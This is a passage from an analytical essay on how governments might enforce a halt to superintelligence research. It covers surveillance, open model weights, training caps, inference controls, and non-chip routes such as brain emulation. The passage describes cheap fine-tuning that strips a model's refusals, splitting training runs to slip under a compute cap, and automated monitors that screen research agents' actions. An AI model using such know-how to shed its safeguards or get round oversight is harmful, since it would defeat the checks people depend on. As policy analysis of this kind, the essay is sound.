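Five people who need no money and tell nobody could escape all these measures. The strongest case for a system that might catch them is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that, under present conditions, devastates the civilisation that discovers it. One kind of black ball would let an individual or a small group cause mass destruction with materials available everywhere.

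Bostrom argues that the usual defences would fail against such a technology. Censorship would not stop somebody from rediscovering it, and nobody could remove the materials from circulation quickly. Punishment would not deter everyone. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the penalty. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a few could be enough. The police would therefore have to stop people while they were preparing. Every state would have to take part, because any that refused would become safe havens.

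Bostrom's example of such policing is the "freedom tag", which everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI systems, which look for suspicious activity and alert a human officer. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person each year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He thinks technology may soon make that price possible; it is not an estimate of the cost in 2019. He adds that the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

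If a gaming card were enough to train a dangerous AI, the argument would apply to AI research. Encryption would not hide the work from the tag, because its cameras could see whatever people typed and read. By Bostrom's proportion, 10 million people with basic AI knowledge would include at least ten who could not be deterred, the number assumed in the screening example. Critics of his hypothesis doubt that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That doubt is less reassuring for AI, because someone can build a dangerous system while expecting it to do good.

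### Objections to universal surveillance

The tag would produce many false alarms but make each one quicker to check. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 8 billion people each year and an officer needed five minutes to clear each case, about 3,700 full-time officers could handle all 80 million cases, but only if they could look into people's homes at will. Five minutes might be too short, since work on a banned training method looks much like any other programming. Bostrom himself says such a system is feasible only if officers can tell forbidden activities from permitted ones.

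Bostrom expects that after an easily made nuclear weapon had destroyed a few cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Screening 70,000 researchers would produce 70 innocent suspects per violator, which is within that ratio, but screening 10 million people would produce 10,000. The public also might not see any destroyed cities before a superintelligence appeared, and Bostrom concedes that without such clear evidence, the will to act may never emerge.

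Abuse is a more serious objection. Bostrom notes that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views, and people who felt permanently on record might stop saying anything unusual. He proposes designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before it operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. He thinks this may be technically possible, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

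The cameras may outlast these safeguards. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who argued that an architecture of surveillance would be difficult to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands, even after years of scrupulous use. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never let people try an alternative. Because a black ball might give only hours or days of warning, Bostrom suggests building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this creates the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one during a crisis, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

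Readers have disagreed about whether Bostrom recommends the tag. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about *The vulnerable world hypothesis* called the tag an extreme hypothetical but predicted that people would report it as a policy proposal. A critical essay on the same forum, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, described his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". When a commenter objected that Bostrom discusses the dangers himself, the essay's author conceded that the wording had been sloppy. Bostrom says only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and he does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

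A milder version of the same objection applies to Scher and colleagues, who do not propose universal surveillance. They admit that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers and chips, but reply that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also propose international oversight, narrow powers and transparency. The comparison with the race is persuasive to readers who expect a superintelligence soon and think its makers could control it. But it does not show that the powers would stay narrow if small teams became dangerous, since the government would then have a reason to check everyone with a computer. Even a tag on every person would record only human activity, so it could miss research that an AI system carried out on its own.

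## Model weights, publications and know-how that already exist

AI models that can do part of a researcher's work already exist, as do papers that explain how to build them and people who have built them. Very little of this existed in 2012, but an enforcer that starts in 2027 has to deal with all of it, and removing it is harder than removing hardware. Seizing 99.9% of the world's AI chips would limit a rival to what is left, but erasing 99.9% of the copies of a model would not set back a rival who still had one.

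### Secret and published weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use the models over the internet. The weights are on servers in large data centers, which inspectors would already visit under a treaty like the MIRI draft. A government could order a company to delete a model or lock its weights away. Nobody could prove that every copy was gone, because even a large model fits on an ordinary disk. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights and takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. But few employees could copy a company's secret weights, so investigators would at least know whom to question.

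Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. A government recall would mainly take the model away from people who obey the law. Ordering websites to remove the file would stop most casual users, but people who already had copies could keep sharing them. Software that searches for banned files usually identifies them by their digital fingerprints, and changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint.

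Open models are a few months behind closed ones. In early 2026, Epoch AI measured a four-month gap, equal to 8 points on its index of capabilities, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found a three-month gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index in June and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model was well ahead of both. The gap may also be widening. In ratings based on human votes, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026).

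The strongest open models of late 2026 include two from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that both can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If these estimates are right, a government that blocked access to every closed model would remove only about four to seven months of progress.

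### Limiting further training instead of recalling models

Because a recall would fail, the MIRI draft only limits how much anyone can improve older models. It caps their post-training at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. A lower cap makes sense because someone who starts from an old model also benefits from the computing that went into it.

The cap is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would probably have prevented DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by training V3 further to reason step by step. Scher and colleagues cite totals of about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for R1. The difference is about ten times the cap, though this is rough because both totals are rounded estimates.

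Smaller changes would remain legal, and some of them matter. The compute for a training run is roughly

C = 6 × A × D

where A is the number of weights that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights at a time. Training it on 10 million tokens, the length of about a hundred novels, would take around 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or less than three minutes on 16 H100s. That can be enough to remove a model's tendency to refuse certain requests, so an enforcer could not rely on developers to publish only models that decline to help with banned research.

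The cap is also easier to break than the main ban. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10<sup>23</sup>. The draft's definition of a training run also leaves unclear whether the compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, someone could exceed the cap without telling anyone by training a model eleven times, each time using just under the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP that requires approval. Inspectors could close this gap only if they knew each model's training history, which they could not learn from a downloaded file.

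### AI systems as research labour

A cap on further training is enough only if existing models are harmless without more of it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially just by being run. AI companies' own reports have since made that judgment much less certain.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did. The median researcher, ranked by use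 of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates its research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", as AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, though none was at AL5.

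These numbers measure activity better than progress. An agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than agent use because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Anthropic used AI to help produce its ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Both companies also have a commercial interest in appearing ahead.

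METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has checked Anthropic's claims from inside the company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the increase to AI, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was more cautious in August, when it did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).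 Both estimates can be right, since Anthropic may also have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help, has not happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it possible but not inevitable. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). But an enforcer cannot wait for full autonomy, because AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

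Open models will probably match the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI were using in August 2026. If they stay four to seven months behind, models this capable will be available to download between December 2026 and March 2027. They might be less useful outside those companies, which have far more chips for experiments and large collections of internal code for agents to work with.

### Why inference would need controls as well

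Once a model can do useful AI research, people can get around a research ban by running it. Scher and colleagues write in their draft that if an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, because the AI might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. Their main argument for stopping before anyone has trained such a model is that governments would otherwise need controls on inference, which they warn would be more invasive than controls on training.

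Even the small clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored could supply a lot of research labour. The number of agents that a cluster can run at once is roughly

n = N × s × u / (2 × A × r)

where N is the number of chips, s their speed, u the share of that speed they achieve, A the number of weights used per token and r the number of tokens each agent writes per second. A model with V3's design would fit in the memory of 16 H100s. If the chips ran at 5% of their peak 8-bit speed, which allows for the inefficiency of generating text, and each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 430 agents. (The figures are illustrative. V3 itself dates from 2024 and is too weak for this work, a better model may be larger, and long documents would slow the agents down.)

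Five people with that cluster would have about 260 agent-workdays for every workday of their own, more than 80 times the ratio at OpenAI. They could not supervise so many agents if most of the harder tasks still needed human intervention, and the agents would have to share the chips with the experiments they designed. At present, the shortage of human attention and chips gives the enforcer some protection, which will weaken if newer models need less help.

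Inspectors would find dangerous inference much harder to recognise than training. Slow connections between chips would prevent large training runs but still let a data center run thousands of research agents. An agent writing a better training method may use the chips in much the same way as one writing accounting software, so inspectors would have to read users' requests and the model's outputs.

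AI companies already do something similar on their own systems. Many check whether users are trying to make biological weapons, according to Scher and colleagues, who doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. Mint reports that Anthropic was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time in August, and that an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions analysed that month, or about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and humans saw around 50 of them.

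So monitoring inference on this scale is possible, at least where the operator wants it to work. But Anthropic was looking for agents that might do something harmful on its own systems. An enforcer would also have to decide whether an ordinary-looking request was part of a banned project, and the user could split the project into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several companies. The enforcer would rely on other AI systems for nearly all of these decisions, because people could read only a tiny fraction of the records.

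Restricting only the most capable models would be less effective because users could switch to the next best ones. In August, OpenAI allowed its new Astra model to run only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers' shift to other models offset about 85% of the drop. These were training experiments inside one company, but users who lost access to a restricted model would have the same reason to switch, and they could run open-weight models on their own hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest cutting off remote access to members' chips and models for states outside the treaty, but those states could still use weights they had already downloaded.

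The enforcer would then have to lower the limit of 16 H100s until the chips still allowed could not run a dangerous model at a useful speed. That limit could be much lower than the one needed to prevent training, and it would have to fall further as developers fitted the same abilities into smaller models.

### Papers and code

Governments could order publishers and websites to delete papers on how to train AI. Such an order would reach the main libraries but not the copies that researchers keep on their own computers. In a similar effort between 1999 and 2006, US government agencies withdrew tens of thousands of pages of declassified documents from the open shelves of the National Archives, but historians already had copies of some, and the State Department had printed others. Language models have also learned from the published papers and code, so someone with an open-weight model could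 ask it to explain a deleted method or write the program again.

Classification would work better on methods that are still secret, because a government could limit who reads them before they spread. There may be many such methods. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by writing that revealing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". However, open developers have stayed within months of the closed ones without access to those methods, so they must have found substitutes or learned from the closed models' outputs. Secrecy would gain more time if the treaty's research ban also stopped them from doing this.

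A government can also capture or hire the people who have the know-how. In the last months of the Second World War, the British and American Alsos mission captured German nuclear scientists and collected information about their work, partly to keep both from the Soviet Union. A secret American programme, Project Overcast, later hired German rocket engineers. The Soviet Union also took rocket engineers from Germany, so the Americans gained experts without denying them all to a rival. Offering AI researchers jobs, as the Moscow center did for Soviet weapons scientists, could keep them from working for a hidden project or training its staff, though it would not erase what they know.

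### Whether expert skills would fade

Some of what experts know is *tacit knowledge*, skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. An AI researcher may have a sense of which small experiments will work at a larger scale, or why a training run has started to go wrong. If nobody is allowed to practise or teach these skills, they might disappear even though the papers remain.

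The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), using interviews with weapons designers and the history of the bomb. They concluded that if design stopped and designers did not train a new generation, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be "uninvented". A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it.

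The early history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the view that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets did not test their copy until 1949. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, yet Britain took more than five years to go from its 1947 decision to its first test. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, though, so a lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the delays.

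A later case is better evidence about the loss of skill alone. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret warhead material, around 1989. When engineers tried to make it again in the 2000s, many of the experienced workers had left and the records were incomplete. The engineers rebuilt the process, but the material was not good enough. They eventually discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, which the original workers had never known. Skills can fade within about two decades, but a well-funded team that knew the material had once worked recovered them in a few years.

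AI skills would probably fade more slowly under the MIRI draft. A researcher who is 30 when a twenty-year halt begins would be 50 when it ends. People could still train models below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without supervision and larger ones with approved methods, so many basic skills would stay in use. The enforcer might not want these skills to disappear, because alignment researchers need them, and so would the people who eventually build a superintelligence safely.

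Existing models could also replace some of the personal contact that passes on tacit knowledge. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because researchers were asking AI agents for help instead. This evidence is anecdotal, and the agents probably benefit from access to OpenAI's own code. But nuclear weapons designers had no comparable substitute for an experienced colleague, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is weaker for AI if capable models remain in use.

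The skills most likely to disappear are those needed to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, because nobody could practise them legally. Losing them would slow a government that left the treaty and tried to return to the frontier. It would matter much less to a small hidden team, which needs the ordinary skills that people would still practise in permitted work.

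## Routes to superintelligence that do not depend on AI chips

Even if an enforcer found and fully controlled every GPU and similar AI chip in the world, a project could still use other kinds of computers, copy a human brain into software, compute with living nerve cells or try to make people more intelligent. Scher and colleagues warn that new ways of developing AI could make their agreement less effective. As of late 2026, none of these routes is close to producing a superintelligence, but the easiest to start uses processors that companies already own.

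### Other computing hardware

Ordinary server processors are closer to AI chips than their reputation suggests. Intel's Xeon 6980P, released in 2024, has 128 cores, and each core has a circuit for multiplying matrices that performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle at 16-bit precision. At two billion cycles a second, the chip can in theory reach

128 × 1,024 × 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second,

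about a quarter of the speed of an H100. At half that speed, 10,000 of these processors could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about nine days. Real runs would be slower, because ordinary servers have slower links between them and less memory bandwidth. But the largest cloud companies own far more than 10,000 servers, though most are older models.

The other alternatives differ more from an H100. The table compares their developers' peak figures, using 16-bit speeds for the Xeon and the optical processor and 8-bit speeds for the programmable and neuromorphic hardware. The analogue figure is only roughly comparable.

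| Hardware | Speed (H100 = 1) | Operations per unit of energy (H100 = 1) | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P server processor | 1/4 | About 0.4 | Energy and slow links |
| Stratix 10 NX programmable chip | 1/14 | About 0.4 | Low speed, hard to program |
| Hala Point neuromorphic system (1,152 chips) | 10 | About 3 | Suits only some programs |
| Lightmatter optical processor | 1/15 | About 0.6 | Converting between light and electronics |
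| IBM analogue chip | Too small to compare | About 4 | Noise and small memory |

Programmable chips, known as FPGAs, contain circuits that the owner can rearrange after purchase. Makers of telecoms equipment and radar use FPGAs, which lets them update a design without making a new chip. The same flexibility complicates inspections, because a chip that handles phone calls on the day of the inspection could multiply matrices the next day. However, it would take about 14 FPGAs to match one H100.

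Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which are mostly idle and send brief signals called spikes. Because the chips compute only when a spike arrives, they can save a lot of energy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) traces their growth from IBM's TrueNorth in 2014, with a million artificial neurons per chip, to Intel's Hala Point, with over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections. It cautions that the savings can shrink in large, dense networks where many neurons fire at once. Today's language models do much of their arithmetic in dense blocks, so a project would probably need a different kind of AI to benefit from neuromorphic chips.

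Optical processors do arithmetic with light. In 2025 Lightmatter reported one that ran several standard AI models, including a language model, at close to the accuracy of ordinary chips. Analogue chips store a model's weights as electrical properties of the memory itself and do the arithmetic there, which avoids moving the weights between memory and processor. IBM demonstrated one in 2023 with 35 million memory cells. Even if each cell held one weight, the language model DeepSeek-V3 would need about 19,000 of these chips. The stored values also drift, which is tolerable when running a finished model but a serious problem in training, where millions of tiny adjustments have to accumulate correctly.

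A limit on computing speed that applied to every type of chip would cover all this hardware, but it would be hard to monitor because inspectors would have to visit large data centers full of ordinary servers, including those of banks and weather services. Controls on chip factories would be less effective against optical processors. Lightmatter made the optical parts of its device with a 90-nanometre process, far older than the 28-nanometre process at which the draft's trade restrictions begin, although the electronic parts needed a newer process.

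### How little computing power might be enough

Slow hardware matters only if a dangerous AI could run on it. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of what an H100 draws. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares four ways of estimating the brain's computing power.

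He gives most weight to estimating the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. In outline, the calculation is

C = S × f × k

where S is the number of synapses (the connections between neurons), f the average number of spikes each synapse receives per second and k the number of operations needed to model the effect of one spike. With 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, one spike every ten seconds and one operation per spike, the result is 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, one spike a second and 100 operations per spike, it is 10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith finds this range plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough.

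A second method scales up from parts of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, but Carlsmith trusts it less because the rest of the brain may work differently. A third uses physics to estimate an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Carlsmith gives a probability of under 10% that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second is required. He only briefly discusses a fourth method, based on how much information moves around the brain.

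The range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 and a million H100s. If the lowest figure is right, an ordinary gaming card would be ten times as fast as necessary. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could run 16 minds as capable as a human's, but if each mind needs 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, they could not run even one at full speed.

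These numbers are estimates of how much computation is probably enough for somebody who has the right software, which Carlsmith stresses may be very hard to create. Training would add much more. One image-recognition model he cites took about a billion times as many operations to train as it uses to classify a single picture. His estimates also leave out memory, and he thinks the experts he reached may have leaned towards low figures. But a design more efficient than the brain might need less computation than any of his estimates, so an enforcer cannot use the brain to calculate a safe limit.

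### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy the software for intelligence from a brain instead of inventing it. Researchers would record how the brain's neurons behave, map the neurons and their connections, and run a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal processes. The result would at first be a human-level mind, sometimes called an upload. It could become comparable to a superintelligence if somebody ran it much faster than a brain, made thousands of copies that worked together, or improved it.

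Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out this plan in a 2008 roadmap. They estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP per second. The range is wide because nobody knew, and nobody yet knows, how much biological detail a faithful copy would need. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, supporting cells and the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons among the details that might matter.

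Mapping has progressed furthest. For decades the only complete wiring diagram was of a worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have now mapped several fruit fly nervous systems, including a male's with about 166,000 neurons. To make such a map, they slice a preserved brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section with an electron microscope, and use AI to trace the neurons from one section to the next. People then correct the AI's mistakes. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

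At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain with 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The real figures could be higher, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The biggest piece of mouse brain mapped in detail is one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the whole. A similar piece of human brain contained about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when the researchers released the map. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that photographing an entire human brain within ten years would take around 30,000 electron microscopes.

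Recording neural activity is a harder obstacle. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, even in the worm. The most recorded in a mouse is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain, using a method too slow to detect single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain will never be possible. Researchers would instead have to infer a neuron's behavior from its shape and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

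Computer models of the brain have already reached roughly human size, but they do not copy any individual's brain. In one study, a team simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the connections from brain scans in which each measured point covers a cube three millimetres wide. The study shows that hardware can run a model of roughly the right size, but it does not show that the model thinks.

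The results announced in 2026 were less impressive than they sounded. In March the startup Eon Systems said that it had connected an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that the company had not released the new part, which joined it to the body. The 2024 model is respectable science. It correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results about feeding and grooming, but its neurons are silent until somebody stimulates them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which seems very unlikely when current mapping projects are aiming for 2% to 3% of one. (Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, owns shares in Eon.)

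After the male fly's wiring diagram was released, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and that nobody has uploaded a fly. The virtual fly shown playing Beat Saber had been trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

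An enforcer could intervene in brain emulation research at several points. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and only a handful of facilities have several of the fastest electron microscopes. Scanning a human brain would produce at least two zettabytes of raw data, an eighth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025, though compression could reduce this about a hundredfold. But scanning may become easier to hide with expansion microscopy, a newer method in which researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary laboratory microscope can show the connections. So far, this method is much slower than the best electron microscopes.

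Running the emulation would also require a lot of memory. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that emulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, emulating a human brain would need the computing speed of only about 26 to 340 H100s but the memory of 16,000 to 32,000. At the low end of that memory range, a project without AI chips could use about 1,300 ordinary servers with a terabyte of memory each, though the emulation would run slowly. An enforcer that monitored only AI chips might miss such a project.

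Brain emulation research might become dangerous long before it produces a full emulation. Scientists who understood how the cortex learns could build an AI on the same principles without copying any particular person. Yudkowsky once described a catastrophe in which a detailed scan of one human brain reveals its algorithms and quickly leads to a brain-inspired AI that doesn't share human values. Such an AI might need far less hardware than a full emulation, and the brain-mapping data could be public by the time anyone realised its importance.

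### Living neural tissue

Some researchers compute with living neurons. They grow human stem cells into neurons on a plate of electrodes, which send signals to the cells and read their responses. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its collaborators reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish had improved at the video game *Pong*. Signals from the electrodes indicated where the ball was, and the cells received predictable signals when they hit it and random ones when they missed. In 2025 the company began selling a commercial version, the CL1, for about $35,000, which keeps the cells alive for up to six months.

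About 107,000 such dishes would contain as many neurons as a human brain and cost less than $4 billion. But a brain's abilities depend on how its neurons are connected, and nobody knows how to arrange millions of cultured cells to do useful reasoning. Larger clumps, called organoids, have no blood vessels, so the cells in the middle starve and growth stops at a few millimetres. Each electrode also reads many cells at once, and a trained culture cannot be copied, so its training is lost when it dies.

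Computing with lab-grown brain tissue would be difficult to control if it ever worked. The tissue uses very little power, and drug companies use the same stem cells and electrode plates to test medicines, so an inspector would have to know what a laboratory was teaching its cells. For now there is little to control, because tissue that plays *Pong* badly is very far from being able to do AI research.

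### Enhanced humans

People could also try to raise human intelligence itself. With *embryo selection*, parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have several embryos tested and choose one partly by a genetic score that predicts intelligence. The expected gain is roughly

G = i(n) × s

where s is how much the predicted intelligence of one couple's embryos varies and i(n) is how far the best of n embryos is likely to be above average. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom took s as 7.5 IQ points. The best of two embryos would then gain 4.2 points on average, the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a hundred 18.8. The returns diminish quickly, and most IVF patients have fewer than ten usable embryos.

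Actual predictors are much weaker. A 2019 study led by Ehud Karavani and Shai Carmi found that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the American company Heliospect was offering to screen 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and claimed gains of more than six points. Scores have improved since 2019, but no child selected this way is old enough for the claim to be tested.

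Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more powerful version, in which scientists would select an embryo, turn its stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. They thought that five rounds might raise IQ by up to 65 points and ten rounds by up to 130, far outside the range of existing data. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown out of stem cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells, but few of the fertilised eggs developed into early embryos, and those had abnormal chromosomes.

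Gene editing could in principle raise intelligence by changing an embryo's DNA directly. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, most of them by a tiny fraction of an IQ point, and scientists often can't tell which of several neighboring variants causes an effect. In 2025 doctors treated a baby for a rare liver disease by correcting a single letter of DNA in some of his cells. Making hundreds of accurate changes in one embryo is well beyond current methods, and many countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos.

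Brain-computer interfaces could be implanted in adults, so if they worked, they could take effect much sooner than methods that require waiting for children to grow up. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the implant's top speed for moving a cursor as 8 bits per second. Neuralink's own engineers reach about 10 with a mouse. The implant is valuable to someone who is paralysed, but it gives a healthy person no new ability. If it connected its user to a powerful AI, that AI would still need computing hardware, which the enforcer could control.

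### The conflict over enhancement

Some of the people who most want to halt AI also want to enhance human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that humanity use the time gained by a halt to do this, because more capable people might be able to solve the alignment problem. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, founded an organisation to promote genetic methods for the same reason. They consider it safer to start with a person, who already has human values, than to create a mind from nothing.

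Yudkowsky's list of pivotal events includes enhancement that makes the best enhanced people significantly smarter than anyone else, and uploading people and running them at speeds closer to an AI's. The list originally mixed good and bad events, so an entry was not necessarily a recommendation. Its example of a non-pivotal enhancement is an expensive method that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points and doesn't reliably help very clever people. Its borderline example is a widely used gene therapy that raises everybody to an IQ of at least 120. By that standard, embryo selection in 2026 is not pivotal, but ten rounds of laboratory selection clearly would be.

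Enhanced people could work for or against an enforcer. A generation that could solve the alignment problem could probably also find a way to train a dangerous AI on a few gaming cards. Uploads are a more serious problem, because a fast upload would be close to what the mandate exists to prevent, and a small error in the copy might change the person's values. But if the halt is supposed to end with uploads or enhanced researchers solving alignment, the mandate has to permit the work that leads to them, so it can't prohibit every mind much smarter than today's humans.

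### What to close now and what to watch

The table ranks the routes by how soon they could matter. The dates are judgments based on the evidence above, and capable AI research tools could bring some of them forward.

| Route | When it could matter | Visibility | What a mandate should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors and FPGAs | Now | High for large clusters, low for small ones | Close now |
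| Neuromorphic, optical and analogue hardware | Late 2020s or 2030s | Medium, because factories are visible but uses are not | Count large systems now, watch the rest |
| AI based on brain maps | 2030s or later | Medium, because much of the work looks like medical research | Watch closely |
| Human brain emulation | 2040s or later | High with today's methods | Watch |
| Embryo selection and gene editing | 2050s or later | High in regulated clinics, lower elsewhere | Watch |
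| Brain-computer interfaces | Unknown, probably decades | High, because they require surgery | Watch |
| Living neural tissue | Unknown | Low | Watch |

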